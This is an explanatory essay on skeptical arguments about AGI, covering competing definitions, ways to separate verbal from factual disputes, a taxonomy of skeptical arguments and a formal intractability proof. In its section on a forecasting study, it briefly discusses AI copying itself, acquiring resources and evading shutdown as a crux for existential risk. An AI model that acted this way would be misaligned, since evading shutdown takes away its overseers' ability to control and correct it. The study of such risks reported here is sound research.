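# Skeptical arguments against advanced AI: which rest on definitions and which can be tested

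## What AI skeptics claim

An artificial intelligence (AI) skeptic argues that advanced AI is impossible, unreachable by current methods, far off, or much less capable than its test scores suggest. A booster publicly predicts that advanced AI will arrive soon, or holds that it is already here. Both terms are meant neutrally. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though people disagree about its exact definition.

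Confident predictions of such machines go back decades. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics." The debate intensified on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra and announced the start of an "AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither man specified a definition or a test, so AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

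### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and its first training task is to predict text. Software splits a collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put the typical total at about 20 trillion tokens in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*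 (2026).

It is not obvious why predicting words should produce anything like knowledge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that a network cannot predict text well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. To continue "The capital of Australia is" correctly, for instance, the network's weights must somehow encode that the capital is Canberra.

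After this stage, a network can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In training by feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict those judgments, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second network. In training by reward for correct answers, the model attempts problems that a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program with tests to pass, and the training makes the steps that led to a success more probable. Reward training goes beyond imitation because the model can find a method that nobody wrote down. However, it requires a way to check the results, which much human work, such as negotiation, lacks.

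An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A surrounding program, called a harness, describes the situation to the model. The model writes an action, such as a command to run or a button to press, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small abstract games without instructions, in which an agent must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve every game in it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. A score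 therefore measures a model and its harness together, and it means little unless the reader knows which harness was used.

Newer models have followed Astra, so its results are a lower bound on AI's abilities in December 2026. AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra formalized and verified it, but outside experts had not yet scrutinized it when AGI Society wrote on September 10. Progress in the physical world is slower. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody has yet built a fully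 self-driving car, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (IT之家, *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

### Four claims that often run together

The boldest skeptical claim is that no machine will ever have general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces human intelligence. They are strict materialists, and their argument does not appeal to a soul or rest on computers being too slow. They grant that language models are very effective in software engineering, provided that people review the output carefully.

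LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, makes the methods claim, that AGI is possible but the present approach will not reach it. He thinks that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own start-up. A world model learns how the physical world behaves and predicts what an action will bring about. Taken literally, LeCun's claim about text covers only systems trained on nothing else, so it does not apply to a model that has also learned from images or from the results of running its own programs.

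The timing claim is that AGI may well come, but not soon. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once made an especially strong version of it, saying that human-level machines might happen someday but that he doubted they would appear in the next couple of centuries. Someone can make the timing claim without any theory of what machines lack, as long as they think the remaining work will take a long time.

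The last claim, the overrating claim, is that present systems are less capable than they look. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the general reason in Scientific American, which is that a machine that passes a human exam may not be able to do what a person with the same score could. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was similarly cautious about Astra in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day the model was released. He called it impressive and cited reports that it was "a genuine advance", but he suspected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and expected it to do best where answers can be verified. He described all of this as very tentative.

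These claims need different evidence, and a finding that weakens one may not affect another. For example, before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved one of its games would still need many more moves than a person. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is evidence against the overrating claim, at least for short, self-contained puzzles. It does little to weaken the methods claim, because LeCun already accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and his doubt concerns the physical world. It does not bear on the impossibility claim, because Landgrebe and Smith are talking about open-ended environments, and ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

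Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their essay on evidence that popular benchmarks are faulty. If all of it is correct, the claim that AI is overrated becomes more plausible, and boosters lose one of their main pieces of evidence. But this does not directly support the claim that no machine could ever have a given ability, because a faulty test leaves the ability unmeasured and does not show that even current systems lack it.

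The four claims have one firm logical link. If AGI is impossible, then current methods will not produce it, and it will not arrive soon. The reverse does not hold. LeCun, for example, says language models cannot become AGI, but he is trying to build it with world models. If he succeeded in 2030, the impossibility and timing claims would be false, and the methods claim would look correct.

### Competing definitions of AGI

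Three of the four claims mention AGI, so their truth depends on what the term covers. When Microsoft researchers said in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done. They disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes. Much of the confusion comes from four ways of defining AGI.

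The most demanding definition requires a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An essayist in The Hinternet argued from this definition that AGI is impossible, then conceded in a follow-up that its defenders mean a system that could *learn* any such task. The essay's example is Karakalpak, a Central Asian language. An AGI must already speak it under the performance definition, but under the learning definition it need only be able to work out the sounds and grammar on first contact, as a human linguist would. ARC Prize uses a stricter learning definition, which requires the system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

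Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it covers, and by performance, meaning how well it does them compared with people. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" lie above that. To earn a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, but physical tasks are not required. The paper rates the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. The scheme defines the percentiles clearly but does not specify which tasks to test, or how many.

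Some definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This gives researchers something to measure, but Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job it could do. They also place OpenAI's threshold at about their Exceptional level, two steps above the Competent level that fits many older ideas of AGI. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because one uses the charter's definition and the other an older one.

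*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposes a numerical score for AGI, which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. The psychologist Alison Gopnik would reject this approach. She says in Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict with each other.

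Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses one that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier: software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Astra wrote new software tools in the middle of unfamiliar games and learned from its mistakes within a session. Forrester concludes that it is AGI, though only just. But Forrester also says that Astra's learning "dies with the run", and that today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague would. Adapting in that way is an intellectual task that people perform every day, so by Forrester's own description, Astra does not meet the definition that requires AGI to perform *any* such task.

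Astra also falls short of AGI by Marcus's preferred test, a set of ten difficult tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet at the end of 2024. They treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. When Astra appeared, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded on any of them. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, has argued since 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI because they could handle an open-ended range of requests, a standard Astra met before anyone tested it.

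### The six arguments

Skeptics support their claims with six main arguments. The intractability argument is that the computing needed to learn human-like intelligence from data grows so fast with the size of the problem that no feasible amount would be enough. The modelling argument is that human intelligence arises from a complex system that mathematics cannot capture, and computers can only run mathematical models. The symbol grounding argument is that a language model's words refer to things only through the people who read them, so the model itself does not grasp what they mean. The embodiment argument is that intelligence requires a body that senses and acts in the physical world. The data argument is that there is too little human text, or that the text records too little of the world, for current methods to reach human level. The contamination argument is that high benchmark scores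 are partly due to test questions or answers that were already in the training data.

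## How to tell a dispute about definitions from a dispute about facts

Most of the six arguments mix claims about what a word means with claims about what machines will fail to do, and evidence can settle only the claims about machines. One way to separate them is to look for cruxes. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. For example, if a skeptic thinks AGI is far off because no robot can learn a new chore in an afternoon, and would drop that view on seeing a robot do so, then how fast robots learn is a crux for that skeptic.

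A dispute is about facts if the two sides expect different observations. It is about definitions if they could agree on every observation and still disagree, because they differ over what a word such as "intelligence" or "understanding" means. The dispute over whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI was about definitions. The same sentence can lead to either kind of dispute. Two people who argue over "Astra is AGI" may disagree only about what "AGI" means, while another two may disagree about whether Astra could hold down an office job for a month.

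Three tests help to tell disputes about definitions from disputes about facts. The claim that "language models do not really reason", which skeptics make in several forms, is a good example to try them on.

### Banning the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The answer is yes if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and no if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so there is nothing more to find out about them.

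In Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, the parties first ban the contested word and its synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle the original question for them. If they find one, the original dispute was at least partly about facts, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they cannot, the dispute was probably about the word. If the new sentence contains another word they may be using differently, they ban it too and repeat the process.

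If the two sides define a word differently, they can replace it with two new words. For "reason", these could be "reason-1", which means reaching correct conclusions on unfamiliar problems that take several steps, and "reason-2", which means applying explicit rules to symbols in the same way whatever the symbols stand for, as in algebra. A booster who cites Astra's FrontierMath score is talking about reason-1. A skeptic who thinks that a network only learns statistical shortcuts is talking about reason-2. If the skeptic accepts that the model will keep solving new mathematics problems, and the booster accepts that it does not work by explicit rules, they disagree only about what "reason" should mean.

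Another pair might still disagree after the ban. One may expect a model's accuracy to collapse when someone changes the names and numbers in a problem, and the other may expect it to hold. They disagree about how the model behaves, and an afternoon of testing could settle that.

### Asking what each side expects to see

The second test is to have each side write down what it expects to observe by a given date, along with a rule for deciding whether it happened (a resolution criterion). If the predictions differ, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If they match, either the dispute is about definitions or the difference will show up only after the chosen date.

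In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a testable prediction in the paper that introduced the octopus thought experiment about whether text alone can teach meaning. OpenAI's GPT-2 had given wrong completions of "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that GPT-3, described in a paper also in 2020, succeeded where GPT-2 had failed. Failure at simple sums therefore quickly stopped being a reason to doubt that such models can reason.

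Bender and Koller also wrote that training on linguistic form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Unlike the empirical claim in the same paper, which failed within months, this one is conceptual. They attached no date or test score to it, and no score could refute it, because a defender can accept every sum GPT-3 gets right and still deny that the model knows what "three" means.

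### Writing the argument out as premises

The third test is to write the argument as numbered premises and mark each one as a definition, a theorem, an observation or a linking premise. A linking premise connects a definition or theorem to a claim about what machines will fail to do.

One version of the reasoning claim compares language models with n-gram models, an older kind of program that predicts the next word from the previous *n* − 1 words by counting how often each sequence occurred in its training text. Guerzhoy takes this comparison to be the point of the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and other colleagues coined in 2021. Written out, the argument looks roughly like this:

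| Step | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning about arithmetic means having a procedure that works for any numbers. | Definition |
| 2. No n-gram model with a fixed *n* can add two arbitrary integers. | Theorem |
| 3. Language models work in essentially the way n-gram models do. | Linking premise |
| 4. GPT-2 gave wrong answers to "Three plus five equals". | Observation |
| 5. So no model trained only on text will do arithmetic reliably. | Conclusion, with a testable prediction |

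Step 2 is easy to prove. If the numbers are long enough, some of the digits that determine the answer lie outside the *n* − 1 words that the model takes as input. Two sums with different answers can then give the model the same input, so it must get at least one of them wrong. But this proof gives the argument little support. It also applies to a language model, whose input is limited too, but only for numbers too long to fit in that input, and such numbers are not why people doubt that models reason.

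The argument depends mainly on step 3, the claim that a network recalls sequences and does not compute. Guerzhoy thinks this is arguably true early in training and becomes less true as training time and data grow. He also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers taught arithmetic to small networks of the type used in language models. Results like these are evidence against step 3 but don't affect the definition or the theorem.

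In 2022, Gary Marcus made a different argument, that human-level language requires symbolic reasoning and that language models cannot do symbolic reasoning. The first claim is the linking premise. If a language model did reach human level, at least one of the premises would be false. Either symbolic reasoning was unnecessary, or the model had been doing it. The success would not show which, so Marcus and someone more optimistic about language models could agree that the argument had failed but disagree about which premise was false.

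*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Every argument about what people should do with machines needs a moral premise, which is rarely necessary when the argument is only about what machines can do.

### Claims that fit neither box

Some theorems depend on an assumption that nobody has proved. The best-known such assumption is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, so that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Guerzhoy notes that arguments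 from intractability and learnability rely on this assumption or on a stronger one that also covers programs that make random choices. Such an argument can prove only that if P ≠ NP, then no fast method exists for a certain task. The assumption is not a definition, and no experiment on a language model would settle it.

Guerzhoy goes further and suggests that a skeptic who believes that minds are physical may beg the question by assuming P ≠ NP. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This inference is hasty, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows as a problem gets bigger, and evolution solved a problem of one particular size, using a whole planet and billions of years. The same problem might be infeasible for anyone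 with fewer resources.

A single success would refute the claim that no machine will ever do a particular sum. But AGI covers an open-ended range of tasks, and a machine that has mastered a thousand of them can still fail at the next one, so no finite run of successes can refute the claim that machines will never do everything people can.

The claim that AGI is inevitable has the same defect in reverse, since no finite number of failures can refute it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a camp of "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and a looser camp of "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will meet those expectations. Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable, as the computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge did in 1983. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, say only that it is likely if current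 trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible.

Evidence can still shift the odds on such claims. Suppose a person who thinks AGI is impossible gave a 5% chance that a machine would pass some test by 2026, and a person who thinks AGI is possible gave 60%. If a machine passes, a neutral observer should multiply the odds in favor of "possible" by 60/5, or 12. This works only if both people state their numbers beforehand. If a skeptic declines to give a number because they think the test has nothing to do with general intelligence, a pass wouldn't count against their claim, but they also can't cite a failure as support.

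Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement between the camps is more philosophical than technical. They trace it to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits predictions about technology, and what path technology follows in the long run. They are probably right that knowing how a neural network works does not answer these questions, but a non-technical question can still be empirical. They report that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that the pace of technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This prediction about technology's long-run path was wrong.

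Other disputes are about words but still matter. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal philosophical dispute would be to declare it over. A court cannot do that. Chalmers points out that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" may in some sense be a verbal question, yet the answer changes people's lives. The same is true of the terms of a contract. If a contract gave an investor new rights on the day a company achieved AGI, the choice between a performance definition and an economic one could be worth billions of dollars. The dispute would then be about which definition the contract uses, or should use, and a benchmark cannot settle that.

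Disputes about consciousness are even harder to classify. Suppose someone says that a model does not really reason because it has no inner experience. If both sides stop using the words "conscious", "experience" and "feel", they may have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is not enough to make a dispute verbal, because people may simply have run out of more basic words. He calls such cases bedrock disputes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that once we know what a system can discriminate and report, any further question about its consciousness is empty. The test of dated predictions does not help either, since two people could expect exactly the same behavior from a model and still disagree about whether it feels anything. If moral status depends on feeling, their disagreement is important, but neither of them can name an observation that would settle it.

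### Guerzhoy's five types of argument

Guerzhoy sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Each argument concerns whether computers can reach human-level language. The sorting uses the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and how much time and memory they need to do it.

| Type | The claim | An example, as Guerzhoy classifies it |
|---|---|---|
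| Uncomputable | No computer program could produce human-level language. | The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, when made directly |
| Intractable | A program could produce it, but would need an infeasible amount of time. | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
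| Unlearnable | A feasible program exists, but a language model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. | LeCun's argument that human-level language needs a world model |
| Lacking representational capacity | No setting of a language model's weights would produce it. | The comparison with n-gram models |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all. | Bender and Koller's claim that form alone cannot teach meaning |

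He separates definite versions of the uncomputability and intractability arguments, which need a proof, from "may be" versions, which are only conjectures. He classes Fodor's argument as a "may be" version because nobody says that people solve the frame problem perfectly.

Guerzhoy finds that many of the arguments are claims about what a model can learn, even when they sound stronger. Universal approximation theorems show that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so it is hard to maintain that a language model *could not* contain a world model. Critics have to argue instead that training on text will not produce one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that such models cannot reason about the effects of interventions, and Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning too. This makes several apparently philosophical arguments much easier to test,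 since researchers can train a model on more data and see what it learns.

The finding partly depends on how Guerzhoy reads the arguments, though. By default, he treats "models lack this mechanism" as a claim about learnability and "models cannot produce this output" as a claim about representational capacity. Someone with other defaults would get different totals. The types are also hard to separate in practice. He finds three of them in a single newspaper essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues, and one passage in it, about moral thinking, could belong to any of the five.

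None of the arguments he formalizes is close to a proof. Sometimes the cognitive science is too undeveloped for anyone to say precisely what people do. Other times the mathematics covers only the worst case, and a problem that is intractable in the worst case can be easy in practice. The main attempt at a proof aims to show that learning human-like intelligence is intractable, but Guerzhoy argues that it establishes something else.

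The taxonomy also leaves out the contamination argument, which is about whether test scores are good evidence, not about any limit on machines. It leaves out the timing claim too, because an ability could be learnable and still take fifty years to arrive. Physical skills such as driving fall outside "human-level language", which Guerzhoy admits is hard to define; he suggests a demanding version of the Turing test, in which experts cannot tell the machine's language from a person's. Finally, the taxonomy covers only bare language models, whereas an agent can use tools. A model that cannot add two 500-digit numbers on its own can write a short program that does, so a limit on the network is not necessarily a limit on the agent.

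### A search for cruxes among forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran an unusually thorough search for empirical cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the project addressed AI's risk rather than its capability.

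Eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours, and the concerned group worked a median of 31.

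Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, then developed four more that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

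Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise their estimate to 28% if it did. They must then lower it to about 15.7% if it does not, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. The "value of information" measures how far a person expects the answer to such a question to move their estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. The "value of discrimination" measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The researchers calculated both on a logarithmic scale because they considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

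The best question for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. In a typical pair, the skeptic gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and the concerned participant gave it 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic only slightly more. If it did not, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. On average, they could expect to end up about one point closer, or roughly 5% of the gap.

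Eight weeks of argument did not change the forecasts much either. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the policy response to AI as their reason, not anything the skeptics had said. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Academic collaborations of this kind change minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% were classed as "complicated".

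The other 95% of the gap could still be a dispute about facts. Extinction is observable, and the groups gave it very different probabilities, so their crux was empirical by the definition above. Its date was too far away for a 2030 question to capture much of the disagreement. Some of the result also follows from the starting probabilities. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which might have moved them more than any single event. They found that the groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations and tended to assume that the world changes slowly.

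These "skeptics" expected AI to become highly capable. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The groups differed more about timing and power. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. Questions about near-term capability made poor cruxes in this study. Whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps on its own by 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group. People who disagree about capability itself, such as LeCun and Agüera y Arcas, might well find better cruxes, since a test in 2030 could measure much of their disagreement.

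## The argument that human-like intelligence is intractable to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal of the six arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that nobody can feasibly produce a human-like mind by training a program on examples of human behavior. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, which means that a suitable program exists, but argue that finding it is intractable. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language.

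### What makes a problem hard

Suppose a host is choosing which of 60 people to invite to a party and has a set of rules to follow. Each rule offers three options, such as "invite Ann, invite Ben, or leave out Cara", and the guest list must satisfy at least one option in every rule. Checking any one list is quick, but there are 2^60 possible lists, about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all. With 100 people, it would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but in the hardest cases the running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of people.

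This puzzle is NP-hard, so anyone with a fast method for it could adapt that method to solve every problem in NP quickly. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. NP-hardness concerns worst-case difficulty, the time a method needs on the hardest puzzle of a given size. Average-case difficulty is the time it needs on a typical puzzle, which depends on where the puzzles come from. If the host has only four or five rules, roughly half of all lists satisfy them, so a few random tries will usually find one. If every rule has only two options, such as "invite Ann or leave out Ben", the puzzle is easy at any size. The host can try leaving out Ann, which forces Ben out too, and follow the forced choices until they run out or contradict each other. If they contradict each other, the host tries inviting Ann instead, and if that also leads to a contradiction, no list works.

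Some problems seem to be hard in typical cases as well. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover two random 300-digit prime numbers from their product, and many encryption systems depend on this difficulty.

Random choices sometimes save a lot of work. To check the claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a program can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million. For their argument to work, van Rooij and colleagues must assume that no fast randomized method solves NP-hard problems with only a small chance of error, which computer scientists write as NP ⊄ BPP.

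Most experts believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it, and it would be false if P = NP. Computational Complexity's June 2026 blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* treats P versus NP as still open. It also notes that AI already provides most of the practical benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. This is possible because the problems people want to solve are often much easier than the hardest problems of the same size.

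### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behavior as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited length that behaves in a roughly human way. Formally, she receives a number *K* and a way of sampling from a distribution *D*. She must find a program of length at most *K* for an algorithm *A* such that, with probability at least δ(*n*),

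Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*), where *s* is a situation drawn from *D*ₙ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | A situation, written as a string of zeros and ones |
| *n* | The maximum length of a situation, used as a measure of its complexity |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviors |
| *B*ₛ | The behaviors that people might show in situation *s* |
| *D* | The distribution of pairs of situations and behaviors |
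| *D*ₙ | The same distribution, for situations of length up to *n* |
| *A* | The algorithm, or "AI", which takes a situation and returns a behavior |
| *K* | The maximum length of the program that describes *A* |
| ε(*n*) | The margin by which *A* must beat chance |
| δ(*n*) | The minimum probability that training produces such an *A* |

"Pr" means probability, and vertical bars around a set denote its number of members, so |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior is acceptable. Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed number *d* they are at least 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large enough.

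This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are eight possible behaviors, and people might show two of them in any given situation, so random choice is right 25% of the time. If situations are up to *n* = 1,000 bits long and both functions are 1/*n*, Ingenia needs a program that is right 25.1% of the time, and her training can fail in 999 of 1,000 attempts and still meet the requirement.

Van Rooij and colleagues make Ingenia's job easier in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, she may use any training method, present or future, and a good enough program is guaranteed to exist. They also allow that the program may run quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding it. They reason that real engineers have none of these advantages, so the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's.

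### How the proof works

The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The task is to work out which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. In the "perfect" case, some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time. In the "chance" case, no program of length at most *k*, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−γ)), where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

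If γ is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, the last term is 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. The two cases are almost as far apart as they can be, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. They call the result the Ingenia theorem. The proof runs as follows:

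1. Suppose that a training method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behavior, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are two possible behaviors, so chance is 1/2.
3. Run *M* many times on these pairs and keep the programs it produces.
4. Test each program on new pairs, and pick the most accurate.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

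In the "perfect" case, each run of *M* has probability at least δ(*n*) of producing a program that beats chance. If that probability is 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If a successful program beats chance by one percentage point, testing it on 250,000 new pairs gives a standard error of only 0.1 points, so the advantage will be obvious. In the "chance" case, *M* cannot find a program that predicts well, because no program of the permitted length does. The procedure is therefore a randomized polynomial-time method that solves an NP-hard problem with high probability. The assumption rules out such a method, so *M* cannot exist.

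The reduction is sound, but it needs the limit on program length. If *M* could return programs longer than *k*, one of them might predict *y* well even in the "chance" case, and the last step would fail. An engineer with plenty of memory doesn't need a program close to the shortest possible. But researchers can prove a similar result without this limit under stronger assumptions from cryptography, as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant noted in 1984.

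### Where human behavior drops out

The pairs in step 2 can come from any source that a computer can sample in polynomial time, including sources unrelated to people. The theorem therefore rules out a method that learns from *every* such source, but not one that learns from human behavior and fails on other sources.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) mainly objects that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* in two senses. *D* stands for people's behavior when they introduce the problem, but for any efficiently sampled distribution in the proof, and their appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof could be valid in the second sense, but then it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn, which was already well known.

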